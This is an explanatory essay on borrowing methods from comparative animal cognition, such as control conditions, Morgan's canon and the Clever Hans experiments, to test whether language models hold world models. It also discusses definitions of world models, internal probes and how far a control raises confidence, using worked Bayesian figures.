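# Using animal-cognition methods to test whether language models have world models

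## World models, and the two ways to misjudge a mind

A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that a system uses to predict or act. A rat with a world model of a maze would have something like a floor plan in its head, which it could use to find a detour the first time it met a closed door. A rat without one might still run the maze perfectly by learning to turn left at one corner and right at the next. Someone who only watches the rat succeed cannot tell whether it has a world model.

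Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of cognition across animal species, have worked on problems like this for more than a century. In the 2020s the same problem arose with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs write fluent and often correct text about places, people and physical events, and researchers disagree about whether world models help produce that text. Several cognitive scientists now want to study the question with the methods of animal research. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) made that case to machine-learning researchers, and others have made similar arguments.

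### How a language model works

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. It then computes a probability for each token that might come next. A separate program draws up the list of tokens beforehand by grouping characters that often occur together. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025) that the number 100 therefore reaches the model as a single symbol, with no sign that it has three digits.

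Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every vector by adding information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and passing the result through a small sub-network. After many layers, the model uses the last token's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed in between are the network's internal activations. If the model represents the things a text describes, that representation must be in these activations.

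The network's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, start at random values. The network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This repeats across a large part of the text on the internet. Nobody labels the nouns or supplies a map. Developers then train the model further on feedback. People or other programs score its answers, or a checker marks its solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A test on a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of both stages.

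Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, opens his talk *Language Models as World Models* (2024) with an example of why the results are hard to interpret. In a short story, Janet wants to buy Jack a top, but Penny tells her not to because he already has one. GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, continued the story by having Penny say that Jack "will get a top" and Janet reply that she would get him one. Although the continuation kept to the topic and gave the next line to the right speaker, it made no sense. Later models get this story right, but that could be because they better represent who owns what, or only because they have better statistics on how such stories usually run.

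### What counts as a world model

The idea of a world model goes back to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, try out actions on it and choose the best one before moving. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea into computing. In the late 1960s, a program named SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks on a table using a hand-built model. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived Craik's idea because a network might build a model of its surroundings through training alone.

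Researchers have not agreed on a definition since. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collects several in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The loosest requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. A stricter one requires representations that preserve the environment's causal structure to the extent the agent's tasks require. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the term has the narrower meaning of a learned system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

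The most exact version comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the candidate world model is something much simpler, the robot's position on a floor plan. Two routes lead from the room to the floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark the position directly; call that function φ. Or a camera can photograph the room (α), the network can process the picture into internal activations (f₁), and a simple readout can turn those activations into a position (g). The network contains the world model if both routes arrive at the same place for every state w of the room:

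φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In practice the match is approximate. Two further conditions keep the definition from being trivial. First, the readout g must be simple, typically a weighted sum of activations, since a powerful readout could compute the position by itself. Second, no equally simple function may recover the position directly from the camera image, because then the model was already in the data and the network did not have to learn it. The second condition matters a good deal for language because, as Li and colleagues point out, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of geography and social structure.

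These definitions differ over simulation. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state, while the reinforcement-learning sense requires a prediction of what an action would bring about. Researchers also disagree about whether good behaviour is enough for a system to count as having a world model. Li and colleagues think it is not, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a stored table of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say that such a program had a model of the game. The definition given at the outset, which follows Craik's spirit and is based on structure and use, also excludes the stored table. It leaves simulation optional but requires the system to draw on the representation when it acts. In their introduction to a Royal Society theme issue on world models in natural and artificial intelligence, Safron, Levin and Klimaj (2026)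 declined to pick one definition.

Andreas avoids the yes-or-no question by ranking models according to what a user can find out from them, with models of the solar system as his examples. The weakest in Mitchell's account of his series is a look-up table, which is a list of stored answers. A user can look up the largest planet only if someone has entered its name. A map of the planets ranks higher because a reader can use it to work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, even though nobody wrote that figure down.

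A map is static, however, so it can't predict the date of the next eclipse. For that, a user needs an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. The user sets it to today's positions and turns the crank until the bodies line up. Its gears fit only the actual orbits, so finding out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that computes gravitational forces. Each of these models takes more work to build and set up than the one before. Mitchell also asks what plays the part of the user when the model is inside a brain or a network, a question the series leaves open.

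In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and somewhat higher when they could write out intermediate steps or use tools. Mitchell, too, knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation. Both were judging models that are now old, but the series is still useful because anyone who applies it has to specify which questions a model can answer, rather than just say that it "has a world model". A network might well hold a map of one subject and a look-up table for another.

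### Over-attribution and under-attribution

Over-attribution is crediting a subject with a representation or ability it lacks. Mitchell recalls a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It performed well on photographs like those in its training set, but its developers noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in their data. The network had learned a heuristic, a rule that produces right answers on familiar cases without representing how the situation is structured. The best-known animal case is Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

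Under-attribution is denying a subject a representation or ability it has. Researchers in early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of a hidden reward, because the dogs did badly when an experimenter moved it out of sight inside a container. Voudouris and colleagues write that the dogs were following the container, and that later tests with other set-ups suggest dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

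People are prone to both errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of three moving geometric shapes. Almost everyone described the shapes as fighting or chasing one another. This habit of seeing human qualities in nonhuman things is called anthropomorphism, and it makes over-attribution more likely. Its opposite is anthropocentrism, the conviction that humans are special, which leads people to dismiss good evidence of ability in anything else. A higher standard of proof makes researchers less likely to credit a mind with an ability it lacks, but more likely to deny one it has. A lower standard does the reverse, so reducing both errors requires a better test.

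Better tests depend on distinguishing competence, what a subject can do, from performance, what it does on a given test. Infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they do not understand it still exists. Many later researchers have argued that the infants do understand, but forget the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements to retrieve it. Memory and coordination are auxiliary demands in this case, things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Tokens can create an auxiliary demand for a language model. Voudouris and colleagues cite work in which models became much better at sums with large numbers once researchers changed how the software split the digits into tokens.

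Good performance can also make a subject seem to understand more than it does. Mitchell's group gave three AI models a set of grid puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside", and asked for the solution and the rule behind it. When the models' grids were right, their stated rule was the intended one about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. In the remaining cases, the models often relied on incidental features, such as the code numbers that stood for colours. The stated rules are self-reports, but Mitchell found that they nearly always matched the grids the models produced, right or wrong.

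### One behaviour, several mechanisms

All these cases are examples of what philosophers call underdetermination. The evidence fits more than one hypothesis, so it cannot settle which is true. The primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, wrote of animals that "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms".

Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to choose the same picture from several options. The animals soon scored above 90 percent, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate responses, one for each arrangement that called for it, and not the rule "pick the one that matches", as a human observer might naturally assume. Both explanations predict the same high score on the training pictures, but they predict different results when the pictures change.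 Changing the pictures therefore creates a control condition, a version of the test in which a rival explanation predicts a different result.

In animal research, the usual rival explanation is associative learning, in which links between stimuli, responses and outcomes are strengthened or weakened. The standard example is Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a sound that had often preceded food. But a dog that has eaten many times in one place might salivate more at everything, so the experimenter uses two tones and pairs only one with food. A dog that has learned the link should salivate more to the paired tone, while a dog that is only generally excited should respond equally to both. Researchers have often treated associative learning as the default because of Morgan's canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do.

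The mechanism can also depend on the training. Rane and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which pigeons did a similar matching task. With a small set of pictures, such as 24, the birds memorised. With sets of up to 768, they switched to a general rule, although nothing else about the procedure had changed. We can infer little from this about whether language models learn general rules, because their training data are vastly more varied than 768 pictures, but they also have vastly more room for memorising than a pigeon.

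A language model may pass a test because it has memorised the answers, a possibility that animal researchers seldom have to consider on this scale. If the test items or close variants of them were in the training data, which is called contamination, a model with only a look-up table can get a perfect score. Quanta's article describes a subtler alternative, the "bag of heuristics", which is a large number of unconnected rules of thumb that together give good answers in most familiar cases. According to the article, this is mostly what current models have.

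Besides adding controls, researchers can rule out explanations by looking for a signature, a pattern of errors, limits and biases that some mechanisms predict and others do not. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely string of words than on an equivalent task with a likely one. We would expect this difference from a system shaped by next-token prediction, but not from one that worked purely by applying the task's rule.

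The other way is to look inside the network, which is far easier than looking inside a brain. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal activations. Andreas and his students tried one on texts about beakers of coloured liquid, with instructions to pour one into another, mix them or empty them. The probe recovered the current state of a beaker about 75 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for assuming that no beaker ever changed. Other researchers then showed that keeping track of which beakers had been emptied accounts for most, but not all, of the probe's accuracy. Andreas concluded that the models probably combine surface tricks with some real tracking of the situation.

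A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Andreas reports that such changes gave predictable control over what the models wrote in at least some cases.

Underdetermination also affects failures. A subject may fail because it lacks the ability or because some background assumption about the test is wrong, and the result alone doesn't show which. Chimpanzee researchers have repeatedly blamed the set-up and redesigned it. Sometimes they were right to, but blaming the set-up could also protect a false hypothesis indefinitely.

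### The proposals to borrow from animal research

The developmental psychologist Michael Frank made an early version of the proposal in a 2023 essay, "Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models". Frank compared studying these models to first contact with an alien intelligence, and observed that psychologists already study one kind of alien, children. Mitchell borrowed the comparison for *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, her December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She then set out her recommendations in a journal article, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026). Rane and colleagues draw five principles from animal research alone. Voudouris and colleagues present their advice as a continuous argument.

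| Concern | Rane and colleagues | Voudouris and colleagues | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival explanations | Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude | Rule out alternatives before crediting an ability | Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls |
| Varied items | Establish robustness to variations in stimuli | Vary test conditions systematically | Devise new variations to test robustness and generalisation |
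| Errors | Study types of failure | Find the source of each failure | Analyse failures and value negative results |
| Mechanism | Keep claims about mechanism apart from claims about behaviour | Allow that success may come from an unhuman mechanism | Be curious about mechanisms |
| Fit to the subject | Meet the system where it is and note its limits | Check whether tokens, format or task structure hide an ability | Separate performance from competence |
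| Human bias | No separate principle; a reason to run controls | Step outside anthropomorphic assumptions | Know your own anthropomorphic biases |

The five principles and the six overlap so much that *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls for merging them into one framework. They differ mostly in emphasis. Rane and colleagues usefully suggest using the term "functional theory of mind" when a language model passes tests about other people's beliefs. Biologists use "functionally" in the same way when they say that meerkats "functionally" teach their pups by bringing them injured prey, which describes the behaviour without claiming that the adults represent what the pups know.

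Mitchell considers control experiments perhaps the most important item on her list, and the one that AI researchers most neglect. In the written version of the keynote, she illustrates the point with a dispute about infants. In 2007, a team showed babies a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a character pushed it up, and in another a different character pushed it down. Nearly all the babies later reached for the helper, and the team concluded that infants prefer those who help. Five years later, a second team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top but never bounced in the other scene. When this team made the climber bounce only in the scene where it was pushed down, the babies preferred the character that pushed it down. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly. The first team replied in 2015 that the new films had made the climber's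 goal hard to see. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI conferences give researchers little reason to begin such an exchange because they prize novelty.

Some researchers doubt that animal-cognition methods suit language models. Rane and colleagues report the objection that these models use so much data and computing power, and depend so heavily on language, that they are unlike any biological subject, and that techniques for subjects without language are wasted on them. Their reply is that comparative researchers already study a wide range of creatures and have still found practices that work across them. They add that tests that rely less on language can help separate fluent wording from a grasp of the concept.

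The first reply is more convincing for the principles than for the tasks. A control condition is useful whatever the subject. A particular animal task, such as learning from rewarded choices over dozens of trials, relies on assumptions about memory and learning that may not hold for a language model, so concluding from a failure that the model lacks the ability could easily be under-attribution. Rane and colleagues' own experiment, on inference along a chain of comparisons, has this problem. The second reply is also limited, because a text-only model receives even a "non-linguistic" task as text.

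In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue for building new tests for AI rather than adapting human ones. This partly agrees with the animal researchers, who also want tests to fit the subject. But a test that fits only AI systems can't be used to compare them with animals and people. Rane and colleagues want to keep that comparison, though they grant that the borrowed methods may turn out less interesting than they expect.

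## Morgan's canon and its use on a language model

The British psychologist and philosopher Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave his canon its best-known wording in an 1894 textbook. He wrote that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale".

Morgan's dog had learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) reproduces Morgan's own illustration, which shows the dog lifting the latch by accident. The dog came to repeat the movement because it had led to an escape, but someone who saw only the finished trick might suppose that the dog understood how the latch kept the gate shut. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, describes the two possible explanations as an abstract understanding of the latch and an association between an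 action and its result. Either would get the gate open, but a latch that opens downwards could help tell them apart. A dog with some understanding of latches should adjust sooner than a dog that has only learned to push up.

*Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry, 2023) describes Morgan's scale as having three levels: automatic behaviour at the bottom, behaviour that experience can shape in the middle, and abstract reasoning at the top. The dog at the gate belongs in the middle. Morgan did not aim to deny that animals are clever. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, describes how he marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble to hammer down the earth over her burrow.

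### Rival readings

One page after stating his canon, Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought the humanlike explanation was often the simpler one, because the easiest way to explain a dog's behaviour at a gate is to imagine what a person would be thinking there. He would therefore have objected to how most researchers now read the canon, as a rule of parsimony that favours the simpler explanation when all else is equal.

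Others read the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism. Morgan believed psychologists had to examine their own minds first and then reason by analogy to the minds of animals. The psychologist Roger Thomas sees a tension here, since a method that starts from the human mind can never be free of anthropomorphism. Curry thinks this is why Morgan needed the canon. If the method always produces a humanlike explanation first, a careful researcher must look for others before accepting it. Curry compares the canon to a Quaker gun, a log set up to look like a cannon, which can make an advancing army reconsider but can't hurt anyone.

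A third reading is evolutionary. Morgan held that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer. The philosopher Adrian Currie gave a modern version in 2021. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, traits that are ancient or evolve easily should occur in more species, so an explanation that relies on them is more likely to be right for any given animal, whether or not the traits are simple.

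Researchers also disagree about what to do when a higher and a lower explanation both fit the evidence. They could accept the lower one, or they could decline to accept the higher one and wait for more evidence. Fitzpatrick calls these the Conservative Canon and the Restraining Canon, and finds that Morgan switched between them. Morgan took the restraining line when his contemporary George Romanes credited dogs with a general idea of "good-for-eating". He replied that a dog need only recognise particular things as edible. He knew of no independent evidence that dogs also had the general idea, so he declined to attribute it to them.

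The behaviourists, who dominated American psychology in the early twentieth century, went further and took the canon to ban any explanation that mentioned mental states. Few researchers defend that version today. Fitzpatrick objects that whether other species have mental states is a question for experiment, which no rule of method can settle in advance.

### What "lower" means, and why it should win

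Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, lists nine definitions of a "simple" cognitive process from comparative psychology, and they often conflict. In 2020, a team reported that two Atlantic puffins had apparently scratched themselves with sticks. Critics suggested that the birds had been playing with the sticks, or carrying them for a nest, and had scratched themselves by accident. The accident is the simpler explanation if a simple process is one that many species share, because few animals use tools. But if a simple process is one that requires nothing new of the species, tool use is arguably the simpler explanation, because puffins already select and handle nest materials.

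The philosopher Elliott Sober found a similar conflict between kinds of parsimony. Suppose humans and chimpanzees solve some problem in much the same way. If both inherited one sophisticated mechanism from a common ancestor, it had to evolve only once. If chimpanzees instead use a cruder mechanism of their own, two mechanisms had to evolve. Counting evolutionary changes therefore favours the higher explanation of the chimpanzee's behaviour.

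The philosopher Tobias Starzak has pointed out that one probability argument for the canon compares the wrong things. Let A be associative learning and B some higher ability, such as reliving past events. The argument is that the lower explanation is safer because every animal with both abilities has A, so P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). But the rival to "A and B" is "A without B", and logic doesn't determine which of those is more probable. If nine in ten species with associative learning also had the higher ability, the higher explanation would start out more probable. In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) explains that Sober found a related gap in Morgan's own argument. Morgan assumed that each faculty could grow or shrink from one species to the next. That assumption allows a species to have either a lower or a higher faculty without the other, but Morgan concluded that only the lower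 could occur alone.

Researchers often call associative learning the "null hypothesis", which suggests that it stands until someone refutes it. A null hypothesis in statistics has that status because it usually states that some variable has no effect, and a researcher can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Associative learning, by contrast, is a positive claim about what goes on in an animal's head, and no such calculation supports it. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that a sceptic therefore has to explain why the sceptical hypothesis should be the null.

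The usual explanation for preferring associative accounts is that associative learning is widespread. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich replies that this may be circular, because if researchers credit associative learning whenever it fits the data, it will look common partly because of their own rule. But not all the evidence depends on that rule. Heyes describes a survey of vertebrates that looked for specific signatures of associative learning, such as blocking, in which an animal that already expects a shock after a light learns little about a noise later added to the light. The survey found good evidence of associative learning in fish, amphibians, reptiles and birds as well as mammals. This is much better support than a default verdict, although Heyes grants that people can sometimes produce the same effects by reasoning.

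Always preferring lower explanations can also do harm. Fitzpatrick gives the example of Karl von Frisch, who took decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. If von Frisch had accepted the lower explanation that bees simply follow the scent on returning foragers, he might have stopped investigating. Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, which forbids accepting any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over its rivals.

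Curry objects that the two kinds of error are not equally tempting, because people, including scientists, tend to see purpose in whatever moves. This tendency justifies examining humanlike explanations more closely, but it is not evidence for the alternatives.

### What the defenders keep

Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, offers what she calls a qualified defence of associative learning. Her main example is an experiment on generosity in six female chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee picked a plastic token from a bucket. One colour earned food for her and a partner next door, and the other earned food for her alone. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often, but they chose at random when there was no partner. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees care about the needs of others.

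Heyes noticed that the food was banana wrapped in noisy paper. A chimpanzee who has often heard rustling just before eating may come to like the sound, much as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a tone. A shared reward produced rustling twice and a selfish one only once. The sessions without a partner don't rule this out, because nobody was there to make the second rustle. Silent wrapping would have been a more useful control. Heyes doesn't claim that the rustling explanation is true. She thinks researchers should always consider associative learning but never assume it by default, and that they have to spell out both explanations in enough detail to predict different results.

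In 2025 Sober, one of the canon's best-known critics, and Hayley Clatterbuck published *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for His Canon*. Even a good argument from Morgan's premises would depend on how minds evolve, as Adrian Currie's version does. Heyes and Fitzpatrick both point out that evolutionary considerations vary by species. They make reasoning about one's own thoughts less likely in a fruit fly, which has a tiny brain, and more likely in an ape whose close relatives include humans.

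Voudouris defends a different use for simplicity, which is to help researchers think of explanations. Scrub jays remember what food they have hidden and where, and for two decades many researchers took this as evidence that the birds relive past events. In 2023 Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner looked for a simpler explanation. They built one computer model that replays memories of past retrievals and another that only adjusts its preference for a hiding place after each success or failure. Both models accounted for the results of 28 experiments. Looking for a simpler process had produced a serious rival explanation, but its simplicity was not evidence that the jays work that way.

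Many scientists seem to use the canon in this spirit. Voudouris, Benjamin Farrar, Lucy Cheke and Halina surveyed 220 comparative psychologists for a study published in 2025. Around half said that either the canon or the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, or both, helped them design control experiments. In an earlier survey of 210 animal-cognition researchers by Farrar and colleagues (2021), over 70 percent endorsed the canon as a useful principle, though many added caveats. These figures measure how useful researchers find the canon, not whether it leads them to the truth.

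Philosophers often write as if the canon required scientists to prefer associative explanations to cognitive ones, but Halina reports that the scientists in the 2025 survey don't appear to see it that way. The associative–cognitive distinction may not mark two kinds of process. Heyes counts associative learning as a kind of cognition that works on "thin" representations, such as memory traces of a sound or taste. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, suggests that the distinction reflects where hypotheses come from, and that researchers borrow some from human psychology and others from learning theory, then mistake the two sources for two kinds of mind.

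A narrower version of the canon remains, which Halina states for animals. If researchers already know that a species can learn by association, they should rule out associative learning as an explanation before inferring something more sophisticated. The rule applies only where there is independent evidence for the simpler process.

### A psychological scale for language models

Suppose a language model reads a story in which Anna puts a key in a box and carries the box to the attic. When asked where the key is, the model answers "in the attic". It may have memorised this story or a close variant. It may rely on word statistics, if "key" and "attic" often occur together in its training data. It may use a heuristic, such as naming the last place mentioned, perhaps as one of many unconnected rules. Or it may have a small world model in which the key is in the box and the box is in the attic.

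Ranking these in that order, with memorised text at the bottom, makes sense if "lower" means a thinner representation, but not if it means fewer parts. With 20 names, 20 objects, 20 containers and 20 places, there are 160,000 versions of the story. A table of stored answers would need an entry for each, while a world model could handle all of them by keeping track of two relations. The conflict that Sober and Fitzpatrick found in animal research is at least as serious for language models.

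Most of the reasons for expecting the lower explanation to be true also depend on facts about animals:

| Reason to expect the lower mechanism in an animal | What remains of it for a language model |
|---|---|
| Many species have it | Only a count of how often researchers find it in similar models |
| It evolved earlier | Nothing, although some mechanisms may form earlier in training than others |
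| It uses less energy | Little, since a standard transformer does about the same amount of computation per token whichever mechanism it uses |
| The animal's close relatives lack the higher one | Some guidance from models with a similar design and training, if researchers have looked inside them |
| The animal has no language, which Morgan may once have thought necessary for reasoning | Nothing |

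Critics of associative explanations of animal behaviour object that they sometimes require an implausible amount of past experience. Researchers can seldom use this objection to dismiss memorisation or word statistics as explanations of a language model's behaviour, because the model was trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

The part of Morgan's canon that carries over best to language models is its guard against anthropomorphism. A language model learns from human writing, so it will tend to sound like a person whatever mechanism produces the words. Readers are therefore likely to think of a humanlike explanation first, as Morgan's psychologist was. They can also make the opposite error by judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

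Halina's narrower rule also still applies, because it does not depend on evolution. For a language model, it would require researchers to first rule out mechanisms that they know from independent evidence to operate in the system. Memorisation is an obvious candidate, as is sensitivity to how probable a string of words is, which affected GPT-4's errors. Heuristics qualify where researchers have found them inside a network, as some have in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on a board game.

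Two conditions keep this rule from turning back into the old one. First, the evidence for a heuristic has to come from a signature or from inside the network, because inferring the heuristic only from its fit to the results would be circular, as Mikhalevich warns. Second, the rule must apply to world models as well as heuristics. In 1920 Morgan wrote that his canon did not exclude a higher process if there was already "independent evidence" that the animal had it. Likewise, if interventions have shown that a network uses a world model for some task, that world model is a known mechanism, and researchers should consider it on related tasks from the start.

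### "It only predicts the next token"

Next-token prediction describes a language model's output and what the first stage of its training rewarded, but not how the network arrives at the prediction. In the story about Anna, a stored answer, a heuristic and a world model are three ways to predict "attic". People who doubt that language models have world models often say that these systems only predict the next token. This sounds like an application of Morgan's canon, but next-token prediction can't be the lower process because it isn't an alternative to any of the three.

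Zak Hussain, Rui Mata and Dirk Wulff make a similar complaint in *A Rebuttal of Two Common Deflationary Stances Against LLM Cognition* (2025). They use "justaism" to mean dismissing a language model as "just" something simple without specifying what capacity it lacks or showing that it lacks it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling and colleagues, examines the broader strategy of explaining a model's behaviour by its causal origins to undercut claims that it has mental states. They find that this strategy seriously challenges generous claims about these models but doesn't refute every attribution of a mental state.

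The sceptic can put the point more carefully by comparing training with conditioning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of associative learning, the strength of an association changes according to the error in the animal's expectation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in one cue's associative strength, ΣV is the total expectation from all the cues present, λ is the level that the actual outcome supports, and α and β set the speed of learning. Next-token training has a similar form. If the network gave probability p to the token that actually came next, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. In both cases, more surprising outcomes cause more learning.

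So a language model does, in a sense, learn by association, but the resemblance is only in the learning rule. The simple Rescorla–Wagner model adjusts only the strengths of links between cues and an outcome. Training a transformer on its errors also adjusts all the layers between input and output. Those layers could come to hold a list of heuristics or a representation of where the key is, and the learning rule alone doesn't determine which.

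Training history can still inform our initial estimate of whether a model has a world model, but it can't replace the test. Next-token training rewards correct predictions however the network reaches them, so it does little to replace a shortcut that works on nearly all the training text. This is a reason to take heuristics seriously before running a test, especially on familiar material. The reason gets weaker as the training text becomes more varied, because more of the shortcuts fail. It is also weaker for a finished chatbot, which has been trained further on feedback.

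### A control in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a control can do. Suppose a researcher starts by giving a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that the model has a world model of the story, and 0.7 to the heuristic of naming the last place mentioned. In the original story the last place is the attic, so both hypotheses predict the right answer. Say the model would give it with probability 0.9 in either case. After a correct answer, the probability of a world model is

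(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

The model's success does not favor either hypothesis, and neither would correct answers to a thousand such stories, as long as both hypotheses predicted every result equally well.

Now the researcher adds a sentence in which Anna leaves the box in the attic and walks into the garden. A model that tracks the key should still say "attic", while the heuristic gives "garden". Allowing for occasional slips, let the probability of a correct answer be 0.9 with the world model and 0.1 with the heuristic. If the model answers correctly, the probability of a world model becomes

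(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If it answers wrongly, the probability falls to about 0.05. The control can therefore provide strong evidence for either hypothesis, which a general preference for lower explanations cannot do.

Under the Conservative Canon, the researcher would have accepted the heuristic after the first story, despite a 30 percent chance that it was wrong. A sceptic who prefers lower explanations might start with a probability of 0.1 for the world model. One correct answer on the control would raise that to 0.5, and a correct answer on a second, equally strong control would raise it to 0.9, provided that the second control tested something new. If the controls are good, people who start with very different probabilities can end up close together, so they don't have to agree on a default first.

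The weak point is the list of hypotheses. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.7 really belongs to another heuristic, naming the place where the box went, which also passes the control with probability 0.9. The probability of a world model after a correct answer is then only 0.54:

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.50 = 0.54

A researcher who hadn't thought of this heuristic would report 0.79 and be overconfident. A story in which Anna takes the key out before she moves the box could expose the heuristic. But the researcher has to think of the heuristic before writing that story, and looking for a lower explanation is a good way to find it.

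## Clever Hans: ruling out cues and memorised answers

In the early 1900s a Berlin horse named Hans seemed able to add, read words, tell the time and recognise musical notes. He answered by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and brass numerals, and rewarded him with bread and carrots. Some observers suspected a trick, but von Osten charged no admission and turned down large offers from a vaudeville company. Hans also answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away.

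In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he traced the horse's answers to a source that dozens of careful observers had missed.

### Questioners who did not know the answer

Pfungst began by asking Hans questions that nobody present could answer. An experimenter held up a card so that only Hans could see the number on it, and asked him to tap that number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Each time, the experimenters also ran the test with a questioner who knew the answer.

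| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The experimenters alternated between trials in which von Osten knew the number he was holding up and trials in which he didn't. When he held up an 8 without having seen it, Hans tapped 14 times. When he knew the number, Hans tapped 8 times. A tired or stubborn horse would have done badly in both conditions, so mood can't explain the difference.

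### Hiding the questioner

These tests showed that Hans needed help from the questioner, but not what kind. Von Osten believed that Hans's hearing was so keen that he could pick up a question spoken only in the mind. But Pfungst found that Hans did just as well when the questioner didn't ask the question at all, even silently, so the help had to come while Hans was tapping.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans answered 89 percent of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not have caused the failures.

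Smaller blinders had given a much less clear result, because Hans kept straining to look around them. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72 percent of those right. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans would have been right about 53 percent of the time without seeing the questioner, which would have looked like good evidence that he could do arithmetic. A Berlin newspaper did report that Hans could still answer in blinders.

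### The cue, and what Hans could do

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Hans began to tap when a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up a little at the right count. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of Mitchell's keynote, describes Hans as reading facial expressions. But Pfungst reported that the cue was a movement of the head, so a questioner could even turn away from Hans.

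To confirm that Hans was responding to his questioner's movements, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and waited until 14, Hans tapped 14. Researchers use the same logic when they change a network's internal activity to test whether it affects the output.

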